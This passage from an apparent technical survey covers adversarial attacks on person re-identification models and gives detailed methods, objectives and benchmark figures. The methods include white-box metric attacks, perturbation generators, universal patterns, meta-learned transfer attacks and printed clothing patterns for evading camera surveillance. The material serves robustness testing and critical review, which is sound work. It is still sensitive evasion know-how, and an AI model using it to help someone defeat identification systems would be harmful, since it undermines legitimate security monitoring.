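Bouniot and colleagues' Self Metric Attack uses only the unaltered image as a guide. It pushes the altered image's embedding as far from the original image's as the perturbation budget allows.

This attack cannot start from the original image. The distance from an embedding to itself is zero, the smallest possible distance, so the gradient there is also zero. In the three-pixel model, *f(x) − g* would be (0, 0), so every update would leave the image unchanged. Bouniot and colleagues therefore first add random noise within the budget. If the noise in the example is (0.01, −0.02, 0.01), the embedding moves to (1.05, 0.99) and the gradient has the signs (+, −, +). The attack then proceeds as before and reaches (1.2, 1.0).

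The noise also affects the direction in which the attack moves the embedding. Noise with the opposite signs would send the embedding to (0.8, 1.0) instead, which is just as far from the original embedding but closer to the person's other image at (0.8, 0.9). The attack would then have improved the match between the two images.

Bouniot and colleagues use the triangle inequality to explain why pushing away from one image usually works anyway. If the altered image is far from the guide, it must also be far from any image of the same person that is close to the guide. Suppose the attack moves an embedding by 1.0 and the person's other images lie within 0.3 of the original. The altered embedding is then at least 0.7 from all of them, regardless of the direction it moved. The three-pixel example falls outside this guarantee because the attack moves the embedding by only 0.2, while the other image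 is 0.22 away. A model that places images of the same person in tight clusters therefore makes this attack more reliable.

### The Furthest-Negative Attack

Pushing the embedding away from the correct images does not lower their rank unless images of other people end up closer. An attack that only pushes may send the embedding into an empty region, where it has to move a long way before that happens. An attack that only pulls the embedding toward another person's image may leave it close to the correct images too, so they still rank near the top.

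Bouniot and colleagues' Furthest-Negative Attack does both. It begins by averaging the embeddings of each identity for which the attacker has images, then selects the identity whose average lies farthest from the image under attack. Let *P* be the available images of the same person and *N* those of this farthest identity. The attack uses the same iterative update to increase

$$\sum_{p \in P} d\big(f(x'), f(p)\big) - \sum_{n \in N} d\big(f(x'), f(n)\big)$$

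The first sum grows as the embedding leaves its own cluster, and the second shrinks as the embedding approaches the other cluster. Using several images of each person also gives a steadier direction than a single guide image, which may show an unusual pose or poor light.

The farthest identity is harder to reach than a nearer one, but it lies in a direction that changes the ranking more. A path towards a nearby identity may hardly leave the person's own cluster. In Bouniot and colleagues' tests, which used about four images of each kind on average, pulling towards the farthest identity consistently did more damage than pulling towards a random one.

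The extra guides add little time. Processing all 3,368 Market-1501 queries on one graphics card took 310 seconds with the Furthest-Negative Attack, 250 seconds with the Self Metric Attack and 80 seconds with no attack. The slower attack took less than a tenth of a second per image, so a tester who has the weights has little reason to run only one of the two.

### How the attacks compare across models and distances

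Bouniot and colleagues ran the main attacks on two ResNet-50 models, one trained as a classifier and one with triplet loss. They ranked the gallery by Euclidean and by cosine distance. Every attack altered the queries with a budget of 5, a step of 1 and 15 steps. The single-guide attack is Bai and colleagues' method with one image of the same person. These are the mAP scores on Market-1501:

| Model and distance | No attack | Opposite direction | Single guide | Self Metric | Furthest-Negative |
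|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triplet, Euclidean | 67.72% | 25.65% | 0.25% | 0.18% | 0.06% |
| Triplet, cosine | 67.22% | 63.02% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Classification, Euclidean | 76.02% | 43.73% | 3.20% | 2.34% | 0.53% |
| Classification, cosine | 77.53% | 75.65% | 0.21% | 0.26% | 0.07% |

Results on the Duke dataset were much the same. Three of the attacks almost completely defeated both models. The opposite-direction attack was far weaker in every case and had almost no effect under cosine distance, where the classification model lost less than 2 points.

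This result is surprising because, under cosine distance, the opposite-direction attack and the Self Metric Attack have the same objective. Expanding *J* gives 2 plus twice the cosine similarity between the altered and the original embedding, so minimising *J* minimises that similarity. The Self Metric Attack also minimises it, and reduces mAP to 0.26%. The difference in results must come from how the attacks carry out the minimisation.

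Bouniot and colleagues give no reason, but there may be one in the gradient that Zheng and colleagues derive. Zheng and colleagues treat the lengths of the embeddings as fixed when they differentiate *J*. At the first step, the result points directly opposite to the original embedding, so it pushes the embedding to become shorter without turning, which would not change the cosine distance. In the three-pixel model, this step changes the embedding from (1, 1) to (0.85, 0.95). Its length falls by 10%, but its cosine similarity to the original is still 0.998. If the lengths are allowed to vary, the exact gradient at the original image is zero, for the same reason as in the Self Metric Attack. The opposite-direction attack does not add noise to move away from that point.

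Shortening an embedding does affect a Euclidean ranking when the system does not scale embeddings to length 1. If the query's embedding shrinks almost to zero, its distance to each gallery image depends mostly on the length of that image's embedding. The images with the shortest embeddings then rank highest, regardless of who is in them. This would explain why the classification model loses 32 points under Euclidean distance and only 2 under cosine distance when attacked.

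The explanation is incomplete, though. Zheng and colleagues also ranked by cosine similarity, and in their tests the attack reduced mAP from 70.28% to 38.24% with a smaller budget of 4. In a real network, the pixel changes that shorten an embedding also turn it a little, and later steps can turn it further. The two teams' code may also differ. The near-failure in Bouniot and colleagues' table is therefore evidence about one implementation and doesn't show that cosine distance protects a model. With the single-guide attack, the classification model kept 3.20% mAP under Euclidean distance and only 0.21% under cosine distance. One possible reason is that a Euclidean attack can use part of its budget to lengthen the embedding, which increases its distance from everyone.

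Two attacks that are almost equally effective against an undefended model can differ widely against a defended one. In the figures that Zhou and colleagues compiled for Market-1501 at a budget of 8, an undefended ResNet-50 had 0.20% mAP after the Furthest-Negative Attack and 0.27% after the Self Metric Attack. On their defended model, the Self Metric Attack left 18 points more mAP than the Furthest-Negative Attack, so testing with the Self Metric Attack alone would badly overstate the model's robustness.

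### A network that produces the perturbation

All of the attacks above solve a new problem for each image. Wang, Wang and colleagues instead train a second network, called a generator, to produce the perturbation. Once trained, it needs only one pass per image. Its main objective is a mis-ranking loss, which turns the triplet loss around. For an altered image *a* in a training batch, the loss is

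$$L = \max\Big(0,\; \max_{n} d(a,n) - \min_{p} d(a,p) + \Delta\Big)$$

where *n* runs over altered images of other people, *p* over altered images of the same person, and Δ is a margin. Suppose the margin is 0.3, the farthest stranger is at distance 1.5 and the nearest image of the same person at 0.4. The loss is then 1.4. It reaches zero only when every stranger in the batch is closer to *a* than the nearest image of the same person, by at least 0.3.

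The generator also learns from a class objective, which pushes the prediction towards the least likely training identity. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested the objectives separately and together on AlignedReID, a model that compares corresponding body parts. Rank-1 accuracy fell from 91.8% to 28.5% with a conventional class objective, 13.7% with their modified one, 4.5% with the mis-ranking loss alone, and 1.4% with the modified class objective and the mis-ranking loss together. A class objective can therefore help when combined with a loss that attacks the distances.

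A discriminator is trained alongside the generator to distinguish altered images from real ones, which pushes the generator towards less conspicuous noise. It processes each image at three sizes, from full resolution down to a sixteenth of the area. This design also strengthens the attack. With a perturbation budget of 10, replacing it with a standard discriminator raised rank-1 accuracy after the attack from 24.4% to 53.3%.

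The method can also limit the number of pixels it alters. It gives every pixel a probability of selection, keeps the pixels with the highest probabilities and removes the noise from the rest. A hard cut-off of this kind provides no useful gradient, so training uses the smooth probabilities when it calculates how to adjust the networks. Altering fewer pixels has a price, as the rank-1 scores on AlignedReID show:

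| Share of pixels altered | Normal noise limit | Stronger noise |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.4% | – |
| 1/2 | 39.3% | – |
| 1/4 | 72.7% | 0.3% |
| 1/8 | – | 0.6% |
| 1/16 | – | 8.2% |
| 1/32 | – | 59.4% |

This agrees with the arithmetic of the three-pixel example, since each pixel has to change more when fewer contribute. Wang, Wang and colleagues say the attack needs at least 1/32 of the pixels, but the model still ranked the right person first in 59.4% of searches at that level, so 1/16 is a more convincing limit.

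The selected pixels lie mostly on the upper body, but their position alone explains little of the effect. Most of it comes from the pattern that the generator puts there. Uniform random noise lowered rank-1 accuracy by only 0.4 points more at the selected positions than at random ones.

A perception loss is meant to keep the changes hard to see. It penalises the generator when the altered image differs too much from the original according to MS-SSIM, a standard measure of image similarity that compares brightness, contrast and structure at several scales. Wang, Wang and colleagues show example images in which the loss clearly improves the appearance. An operator might still notice changes in an image with a high similarity score, particularly with a budget of 16.

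With that budget, they compared their generator with PGD, a standard iterative attack, and GAP, an earlier generator. These are the rank-1 scores for five of the models they attacked on Market-1501:

| Model | No attack | PGD | GAP | Mis-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.1% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 89.9% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| AlignedReID | 91.8% | 10.2% | 10.1% | 1.4% |
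| PCB | 88.6% | 6.1% | 6.8% | 5.0% |
| HACNN | 90.6% | 6.1% | 2.3% | 0.9% |

The new attack does best or ties for best on all five, although its lead is large only on AlignedReID and HACNN. Wang, Wang and colleagues write that every rank-1 score fell below 3.9%, but PCB, which divides the body into horizontal strips, still scored 5.0%. They also suggest that HACNN's attention mechanism, which gives some parts of the image more weight, may make it easier to attack, because HACNN has the lowest score. But a difference between 0.9% and 1.2% is weak evidence for that, and Bai and colleagues found HACNN unusually resistant to attacks computed on other models.

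Zheng and colleagues had earlier attacked another copy of PCB with the same budget of 16. Their opposite-direction attack left it with 34.00% rank-1 accuracy, so PCB looked fairly robust at the time. The later PCB result suggests that much of this apparent robustness was due to the weakness of the attack.

An attacker who has the weights can use the budget more efficiently with the Furthest-Negative Attack than with the generator. The generator left the ResNet-50 with 4.4% mAP at a budget of 16, while the Furthest-Negative Attack left Bouniot and colleagues' classification model, a ResNet-50 trained differently, with about 0.5% at a budget of 5. The generator is more useful for altering many images quickly or attacking a model whose weights are secret.

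### Newer architectures

All the white-box results above come from convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image. Even Zhou and colleagues' recent tests use only ResNet-50 and APNet, which is also convolutional. Many newer re-ID models use transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare the patches with one another. Some also start from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text.

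The evidence on these designs comes from attacks computed on other models. *Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification* (2024) includes the transformer TransReID among its targets, and *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion* (2025) reports substantial losses for CLIP-ReID. An attacker with the weights can do at least as much damage by starting from the same altered images and improving them with the model's own gradient. A model's score under a transferred attack is therefore an upper limit on its score in a white-box test.

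The metric attacks require only an embedding and its gradient. A tester with access to a transformer or CLIP-based model can therefore run the Self Metric and Furthest-Negative attacks on it without adapting them, using the deployed system's distance function and scaling.

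## Attacking a model the attacker cannot see

Most attackers without the target's weights compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and rely on it transferring to the target. Perturbations can transfer because re-ID networks tend to use similar features, such as the colour of a coat or the outline of a bag, so a change that hides a feature from one network may hide it from another. Transfer is less reliable the more the target differs from the surrogate.

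### Three gaps

*Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification*, by Bian, Liu and colleagues, distinguishes three gaps that an attack may have to cross. An architecture gap exists when the attacker's model and the target model have different designs, such as a ResNet-50 and a transformer. A dataset gap exists when the attacker prepares the attack on footage from one place and then alters images from another. A camera gap exists when the target model has to search images unlike those it was trained on. For example, a vendor may train a product on footage from one city and install it in another, where the cameras, light and clothing are different.

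Attacks on image classifiers usually have to cross only the architecture gap, because the attacker and target use the same classes and similar images. An outsider attacking a commercial re-ID product will probably face all three gaps.

### Different models, same training images

The earliest systematic test crossed only the gap between models. Bai and colleagues altered gallery images from Market-1501 with a budget of 5, using a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and tested the results on five other models trained on the same images. These are the mAP scores:

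| Target | No attack | One step | Iterative | Iterative with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The surrogate itself | 77.52% | 7.05% | 0.37% | 0.76% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 78.21% | 33.73% | 25.12% | 22.18% |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.08% | 36.43% | 29.42% | 25.53% |
| ResNet-50 with triplet loss | 67.86% | 30.53% | 24.11% | 21.43% |
| Mancs | 82.50% | 43.49% | 34.68% | 30.90% |
| HACNN | 75.28% | 44.00% | 43.51% | 37.98% |

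The second ResNet-50 has the same architecture and training images as the surrogate and differs only in its loss and weights. Even so, it kept 32% of its clean mAP under the momentum attack, about as much as DenseNet-121 and slightly more than ResNeXt-50. This suggests that an attacker gains little from learning that a product uses a ResNet-50.

Momentum, which steps by the sign of a running total of gradients, helped against every model except the surrogate. Before adding each new gradient to the total *g*, the attack scales it so that its absolute entries sum to 1:

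$$g_{n+1} = \mu\, g_n + \frac{\nabla d(x_n)}{\lVert \nabla d(x_n) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{n+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\big(x_n + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{n+1})\big)$$

Bai and colleagues set μ to 1, so old gradients count as much as new ones. Suppose the scaled gradients for one pixel value over three steps are in the ratio +3, −2, +1. The plain attack moves the value up, down and up again. With momentum, the running totals are 3, 1 and 2, so the value moves up every time. A brief change of sign often reflects a fine detail of the surrogate near the current image, which another network is unlikely to share. A direction that persists over several steps is more likely to affect features that both networks use.

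In their ensemble attack, Bai and colleagues computed the distance between two images with three networks and used the average as the objective. They could not average class scores because the networks may have different numbers of classes, but every network produces a single distance. A perturbation that exploits a weakness specific to one network raises only one of the three distances, so the attack favours perturbations that raise all three.

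The best single surrogate, DenseNet-121, left the first ResNet-50 with 22.29% mAP, and an ensemble of the other three baselines reduced this to 14.55%. With momentum, an ensemble of the three baselines trained with cross-entropy loss reduced HACNN's mAP from 37.98% to 30.45% and Mancs's from 30.90% to 22.75%. The attack was less effective on the networks in the ensemble, which together kept 6.85% mAP, because it had to divide its budget between them. Momentum also mattered less with an ensemble. On Market-1501, the plain iterative attack was slightly better against three of the four baselines left out of an ensemble, though momentum still improved the attack on HACNN by two to three points.

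Some models make poor surrogates. When the triplet-trained ResNet-50 was the surrogate, the momentum attack left the other five models with between 32% and 48% mAP. A tester who tried only this surrogate would have considered all five fairly robust.

### Generators and borrowed identities

Wang, Wang and colleagues designed their generator to produce perturbations that transfer between models. They reason that adversarial perturbations are made of genuine image features, not random flaws, so a generator that learns more general features should fool more models. Their discriminator, which takes each image at three sizes, therefore combines features from the coarsest scale with those from the next finer one, and repeats this until it reaches a quarter of the original resolution. The generator cannot fool this discriminator by relying on detail at a single scale.

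The generator was trained against AlignedReID on Market-1501 and then used, with a perturbation budget of 16, on other models and datasets. The attack reduced AlignedReID's rank-1 accuracy to 1.4%.

| Gap | Target model | Images | Rank-1 before | Rank-1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | AlignedReID | CUHK03 | 61.5% | 4.9% |
| Dataset | AlignedReID | DukeMTMC-reID | – | 17.7% |
| Dataset | AlignedReID | MSMT17 | – | 35.1% |
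| Architecture | HACNN | Market-1501 | 90.6% | 14.8% |
| Architecture | LSRO | Market-1501 | 89.9% | 17.0% |
| Architecture | PCB | Market-1501 | 88.6% | 31.7% |
| Both | HACNN | CUHK03 | 48.0% | 3.6% |
| Both | LSRO | DukeMTMC-reID | 72.0% | 19.4% |

Wang, Wang and colleagues write that the attack across datasets works almost as well as the white-box attack. That is fair for CUHK03, a dataset of 1,467 people on which the models also do worse without an attack, but not for MSMT17, where the model still ranks the right person first in more than a third of searches. The attack was also weaker in the reverse direction, where AlignedReID still scored 34.3% on Market-1501 against a generator trained on CUHK03.

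The MSMT17 experiment tested whether the attack transfers to a model trained on a different dataset. The target was a research model with the same architecture as the surrogate, and its developers had trained it on images from the same cameras as the queries. The result has been presented as proof that the attack would work on real systems, because MSMT17 covers many scenes and times of day, but the experiment did not test the attack on a different architecture or on a model trained without images from the query cameras.

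Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Look Closer to Your Enemy*, kept most of this design but gave the generator information about how the surrogate recognises people. They call the method teacher-student mimicking, and it has four parts:

1. They take the early layers of the surrogate, freeze them and attach a memory that holds one vector, or prototype, for every training identity.
2. The memory learns to recognise the training identities from the features that the frozen layers compute. It compares the features at each position in the image with every prototype and returns a weighted blend, in which the most similar prototypes count most.
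3. The generator encodes the image, retrieves a blend from the memory and uses it to produce noise. Another small network chooses where on the image to put the noise.
4. The discriminator decides which training identity the altered image shows, or labels it a fake.

The attack aims to make the altered image look to the model like one particular other person, not just unlike the original. Wang, Guo and colleagues say it does about as well on unseen models and datasets as in a white-box test. They found that attacks built on SPGAN, a surrogate model adapted to new cameras using generated images, transferred best to other models.

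Their other experiments cast doubt on the explanation, though. One version of the memory recognised people with 61.3% rank-1 accuracy and another with 85.2%, but the attacks built on them reduced the target's accuracy to 5.5% and 5.6%. If the attack depended on knowledge of identities, the better memory should have made it stronger. The attack was also about equally strong when they used frozen layers from other models. They suspect that the mis-ranking loss, which the method shares with the earlier generator, dominates the training.

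### One perturbation for every image

A universal perturbation is a fixed pattern that an attacker can add to any image. The attacker computes it once and doesn't need to know what the person looks like, so an attacker with access to a video feed could add it to every crop as it arrives.

*Beyond Universal Person Re-ID Attack* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2019) learned such a pattern from 800 training images with a budget of 10. The pattern starts at zero. In each batch of 32 images, every image serves in turn as the query, with the others as its gallery. The attack adjusts the pattern to lower the average precision of these small searches, and brings any value over the budget back to the limit.

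Average precision depends on the order of the images, and a tiny change in distance usually leaves the order unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Ding and colleagues avoid this by assigning the distances to overlapping bins. If the bins are centred on 0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, an image at distance 0.6 counts as 0.8 of an image in the bin at 0.5 and 0.2 of an image in the bin at 1.0. If it moves to 0.7, the shares become 0.6 and 0.4. The precision calculated from the bins therefore changes smoothly with the distance, and the attack can use its gradient.

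This objective produces a pattern that works well against the surrogate but poorly against other networks. Ding and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the differences between neighbouring pixels in the altered image. On a plain grey row of four pixels, the changes +10, −10, +10, −10 create three jumps of 20, so the sum of squared differences is 1,200. The changes +10, +10, −10, −10 create one jump of 20, so the sum is 400. Both patterns use the whole budget, but the second incurs a smaller penalty.

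The penalty does not use the surrogate's structure or weights. Ding and colleagues argue that it keeps the altered image statistically close to a natural one and stops the pattern from fitting a single network too closely. The next table shows how much of its mAP on Market-1501 each target model lost when the surrogate was a ResNet-50. For the last two columns, the attacker prepared the pattern on MSMT17.

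| Target | Market-1501, no penalty | Market-1501, penalty | MSMT17, no penalty | MSMT17, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.4% | 93.2% | 83.7% | 80.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 40.5% | 88.0% | 29.6% | 82.9% |
| VGG16 | 46.1% | 92.2% | 38.8% | 89.4% |
| SENet154 | 28.4% | 97.1% | 21.4% | 85.5% |
| ShuffleNet | 55.1% | 87.0% | 55.7% | 68.4% |

The penalty weakens the attack by only a few points when the target shares the surrogate's architecture, and it at least doubles the damage to DenseNet-121 and SENet154. Changing the architecture weakens the attack far more than changing the dataset if the penalty is left out. With the penalty, a new architecture reduces the damage by only about 2 points on average, while a new dataset reduces it by 13 points against the ResNet-50.

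Ding and colleagues also report a large lead over eight other attacks. Most of those attacks normally compute a new perturbation for each image, but Ding and colleagues converted them to produce a single pattern, so the comparison doesn't show how well the originals transfer.

Bian and colleagues later found weaker transfer. They retrained the attack on DukeMTMC-reID with a budget of 8 and used it on eight unseen models trained and tested on Market-1501. Average mAP fell from 76.7% to 39.8%, a relative drop of 48%. The smaller budget probably explains part of the difference, and the choice of targets, which included two transformers, may also contribute.

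### Meta-learning: practising on an unseen target

A generator or universal pattern trained on several models learns to defeat those models. Meta-learning instead trains it on one model and judges it on another, which stands in for the unseen target. The attack by Bian and colleagues, called MTGA, shows the procedure most clearly. They hold three surrogates (a ResNet-50 baseline, PCB and a vision transformer) and three datasets. One practice round goes as follows:

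1. Draw a surrogate and a batch of images, such as PCB and images from DukeMTMC-reID. Draw a different surrogate and different images for the test, such as the transformer and images from CUHK03.
2. Calculate how well the generator attacks PCB, and take a trial step that would improve it. If θ stands for the generator's weights, the trial weights are

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta)$$

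3. Use the generator with the trial weights to attack the transformer, which had no part in the trial step. The result is the test loss, L_test(θ′).
4. Go back to the original weights θ and change them in the direction that lowers the test loss.

Each update averages the results of five such rounds. The generator thus learns to make the kind of change that, when it helps against one model and dataset, also helps against another. For a small step η, the test loss is approximately

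$$L_{\text{test}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{test}}(\theta) - \eta\, \nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta) \cdot \nabla L_{\text{test}}(\theta)$$

The last term is the dot product of the two gradients. If they are (2, 1) and (1, 2), the dot product is 4, and a step of 0.1 against the first model also lowers the loss on the second by about 0.4. If they are (2, −1) and (−1, 2), the dot product is −4, and the same step raises the second loss by about 0.4. An ordinary ensemble trains on the sum of the two losses, which has no term favouring gradients that point in similar directions.

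#### Practising on virtual people

Yang and colleagues brought meta-learning to re-ID attacks in *Learning to Attack Real-World Models for Person Re-identification via Virtual-Guided Meta-Learning* (2021). They learned a universal perturbation on a real dataset and tested it on PersonX, a dataset of computer-generated images of people. The images come with correct identity labels and don't require filming anyone. The same group later added a colour change to the perturbation.

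Bian and colleagues retested the perturbation without the colour change, using a ResNet-50 surrogate and DukeMTMC-reID. It reduced the mAP of a ResNet-50 trained on Market-1501 from 75.5% to 4.2%, lower than any other attack in the comparison, including MTGA at 10.8%. Against eight unfamiliar architectures, however, it reduced the average mAP only from 76.7% to 59.6%. Its training had simulated transfer to new images but not to new networks.

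#### A meta-learned generator

Subramanyam (2023), in *Meta Generative Attack on Person Reidentification*, combined meta-learning with a generator and a mask. To try to close the architecture gap, the mask dims the parts of the image to which the surrogate is most sensitive before the image reaches the generator. The method finds these parts from the gradient of a triplet loss, which compares the image with a slightly modified copy and with the most distant image in the batch. A pixel value with a gradient of zero is multiplied by 0.5, and one with a gradient of 3 by about 0.05. The generator then has to use features that matter less to this surrogate but may matter more to other models.

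The effect of the mask was small. With a ResNet-50 surrogate on Market-1501 and a budget of 16, it lowered the rank-1 accuracy of MLFN, another re-ID network, from 3.23% to 1.87%. Subramanyam calls this a 42% gain, but the difference is about one query in 70. HACNN's rank-1 accuracy fell from 42.01% to 39.99%.

Meta-learning made much more difference. Subramanyam trained the generator on Market-1501, evaluated it on MSMT17 during meta-learning and attacked models on DukeMTMC-reID. Adding meta-learning to the generator reduced rank-1 accuracy under attack from 24.86% to 7.49% for a ResNet-50 and from 24.10% to 7.40% for MLFN, but did not help against HACNN. In a comparison on PCB with a perturbation budget of 8, the attack left rank-1 accuracy at 31.70% when trained with the virtual people of PersonX and 21.85% when trained with MSMT17. Real footage from another site was more useful than virtual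 people, at least for this generator. Subramanyam reports 39.9% for the perturbation by Yang and colleagues in the same comparison.

HACNN was vulnerable once the surrogate changed. Without the mask or meta-learning, the generator reduced HACNN's mAP on Market-1501 to 32.57% with a ResNet-50 surrogate and to 16.39% with AlignedReID. Adding both to the AlignedReID attack lowered it to 4.85%. MTGA reduced HACNN to 11.5% with half the budget, one of the lowest scores among MTGA's eight targets. Much of the robustness that Bai and colleagues observed in HACNN therefore seems to have come from a poor match with their surrogates.

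Subramanyam also considered an attacker who has footage from another site but no identity labels for it. An attack prepared on unlabelled MSMT17 images cut the rank-1 accuracy of OSNet, a small re-ID network, from 94.2% to 47.56% on Market-1501. With labels and the mask, the attack cut accuracy to 33.07%. Attacks prepared on the smaller Market-1501 were weaker against OSNet on MSMT17, where accuracy fell from 74.9% to 66.28% without labels and to 56.11% with them. An attacker with a modest collection of images may thus do little damage to a model trained on a larger, more varied collection, even with a budget of 16.

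### Crossing all three gaps

MTGA adds two techniques to its practice rounds. The first divides the perturbation into patches and, in 80% of cases, erases a random fifth of them before the test. The erasure is likely to ruin an attack concentrated on the one region that PCB relies on, so the generator learns to disturb the whole body.

The second method imitates a model trained on footage from other cameras. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a stored mean from each feature and divide by a stored measure of spread. Both numbers reflect the images used to train the network. The attack mixes them with the corresponding numbers from another dataset in random proportions, which produces many variants of the network without further training. For example, suppose a feature has the value 6, the stored mean is 4 and the spread is 2. The layer then outputs (6 − 4)/2 =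 1. If the other dataset has a mean of 2 and a spread of 1, an equal mix gives a mean of 3 and a spread of 1.5, so the output becomes (6 − 3)/1.5 = 2.

Bian and colleagues then tested MTGA in six situations, all with a budget of 8. The surrogate models were trained on DukeMTMC-reID. VIPeR is an older and smaller re-ID dataset that neither the attacker nor the target model's developers had used.

| Gaps crossed | Images attacked | Target trained on | mAP before | mAP after | Share lost |
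|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | DukeMTMC-reID | DukeMTMC-reID | 65.0% | 7.7% | 88% |
| Dataset | Market-1501 | Market-1501 | 77.6% | 24.9% | 68% |
| Architecture, dataset | Market-1501 | Market-1501 | 76.7% | 23.3% | 70% |
| Architecture, camera | DukeMTMC-reID | Market-1501 | 21.6% | 8.7% | 60% |
| Dataset, camera | VIPeR | Market-1501 | 38.0% | 21.0% | 45% |
| All three | VIPeR | Market-1501 | 38.0% | 18.5% | 51% |

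Once the attack has to work on a new dataset, an unfamiliar architecture makes no visible difference. Wang, Guo and colleagues had concluded instead that differences between models matter more than differences between datasets. The number of surrogates may explain the disagreement. In the same tests, the mis-ranking generator, trained on a single ResNet-50, cut that architecture's mAP on the new dataset by 64%, but cut the mAP of unfamiliar architectures by only 44% on average. Three surrogates of different types may cover most of what an unfamiliar network relies on.

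The camera gap lowers scores even without an attack, and models trained on Market-1501 average only 38.0% mAP on VIPeR. The attack removes about half of that, a smaller share than in the easier tests, but the searches that still succeed may be the easy ones, where the person has a bright coat or an unusual bag. An operator would have more to gain from retraining the system on local footage than the attack takes away.

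Bian and colleagues report that when both architecture and dataset are new, MTGA removes a share of mAP 20 percentage points larger than the best earlier method does. Most of this lead comes from training with three surrogates and three datasets, while the earlier methods had one of each. With equal resources, the lead shrank to 7.6 points. MTGA left 23.3% mAP with meta-learning and 27.6% when trained as an ordinary ensemble. The full method took 11.2 hours to train, compared with 4.0 for a simple generator. A tester with limited time would therefore gain more from adding a second and third surrogate than from using a more elaborate training method.

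### Transformers and CLIP-based models

MTGA did less damage to transformers than to convolutional networks. When both the architecture and dataset were new, it reduced the mAP of two transformers, TransReID and PAT, from 86.6% to 37.9% and from 78.4% to 40.5%. The average mAP of the six convolutional targets fell from 74.8% to 18.0%. This gap remained even though one of the attack's three surrogates was a transformer. With only a ResNet-50 as surrogate, a basic version of the generator left TransReID at 68.4% mAP.

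Recent models are not necessarily resistant to attack. CLIP-ReID's mAP fell from 89.6% to 46.8%, and the share of searches in which it ranked the right person first fell from 95.5% to 53.7%. The mAP of PASS, a model pretrained without identity labels, fell further, from 92.2% to 15.9%.

Transformers also lose some of their apparent resistance when the attacker has the weights. In a white-box test with a budget of 16, Wang, Guo and colleagues cut TransReID's rank-1 accuracy from 95.1% to 0.9%. A buyer told that a transformer-based product withstands adversarial attacks should ask which surrogates the vendor used, and whether any was a transformer trained on similar footage.

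### Searching for a weakness

An attacker who can use the target's search function can see which gallery images the target ranks close to a query. Subramanyam describes an earlier attack that collects the returned images, forms triplets from them, and uses these for training with a triplet loss. The attacker learns about how the target measures similarity without seeing its weights or needing a surrogate that happens to resemble it.

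Repeated searches with slightly different versions of one picture would be easy to spot in a log, so the number of searches matters as much as the final score. Any claim about a query-based attack should include both. None of the transfer attacks above was compared with a query-based attack, so their results don't show which approach would suit an attacker who can run searches.

### Research models and deployed products

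Bai and colleagues, Ding and colleagues, Bian and colleagues, Subramanyam and both Wang teams tested research models on public datasets. None tested a deployed or commercial re-ID system. The "real-world system" that Wang, Wang and colleagues report fooling was a service for detecting people and their attributes, which is a different task. They say in an appendix that they knew of no re-ID service open to the public.

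Like most pixel-level tests, their experiments alter the finished crop. The vendor of a deployed system may also have trained it on far more private footage than any public dataset contains. The scores above are therefore evidence that keeping a model's weights secret is weak protection, but they cannot give the success rate against a particular product. To measure that rate, a tester needs permission to submit altered images to the product itself. The test also needs perturbations prepared on several surrogate models, and control images with random noise of the same strength.

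## Printing an adversarial pattern on clothing

An attacker without access to a re-ID system's computers can still change what its cameras film by wearing a printed shirt. The wearer controls only the choice of colours for the cloth, and the printer, the weather, the wearer's movements and the camera all alter those colours.

### Between the shirt and the crop

A printer cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show, and very bright or saturated colours come out duller. Sunlight, shade and street lamps change the colours again, and each camera applies its own colour correction and compression. The cloth folds, and an arm or a bag strap can cover part of the print. From the side, a pattern on the chest looks narrow, and part of it disappears around the body.

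A printed pattern loses detail in the image as the wearer gets further from the camera. If a person 1.7 m tall takes up 400 pixels of a frame's height, a print 30 cm high covers about 71 of them. At four times the distance, the person takes up 100 pixels and the print about 18. The system enlarges the crop to the network's input size, but this does not restore the detail, so a printed attack has to rely on fairly large areas of colour. The useful range can be very short. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), which concerns detectors, reports that a printed patch 24 cm square worked best at 1 to 1.5 m.

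In return, the wearer has no perturbation budget and can use any colour that a printer can produce.

The hardest condition is that the print has to make the query and gallery images less alike even though it appears in both. It also has to do this repeatedly. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, point out that fooling a system in one frame may achieve little if the system identifies the person later.

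### How one pattern can look different to two cameras

*advPattern*, by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, was to their knowledge the first physical attack on re-ID, and it is still the main test of a printed pattern against ordinary colour cameras. Images from one camera share a style, such as a colour cast or a viewing angle, which differs from that of other cameras. The attack exploits these differences by finding a pattern that makes the network exaggerate them.

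In a simplified example, one camera records a patch of the print at a brightness of 0.6, and another records it at 0.5. If a feature in the network responds strongly above 0.55 and hardly at all below, the patch would activate that feature in the first camera's image but not in the second's. An ordinary white shirt, recorded at 0.9 and 0.8, would activate it in both. The attacker wants a pattern that makes many features respond differently between the two cameras.

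The attacker starts with photographs of themselves taken from the surveillance cameras' positions, at various distances and angles, and adds shifted and rescaled copies. Each step of the optimisation draws three of these images. The images *o* and *p* come from the same camera and *n* comes from a different one. The program overlays the current pattern on all three and computes the model's similarity score *s* for two pairs. For evasion, it adjusts the pattern to lower

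$$s(o', n') - \beta\, s(o', p')$$

where the prime marks an image with the pattern and β sets the weight of the second term. Suppose β is 1, the similarity between cameras is 0.85 and the similarity within a camera is 0.90. The objective is then −0.05. A pattern that reduces the first to 0.45 and the second only to 0.85 lowers the objective to −0.40.

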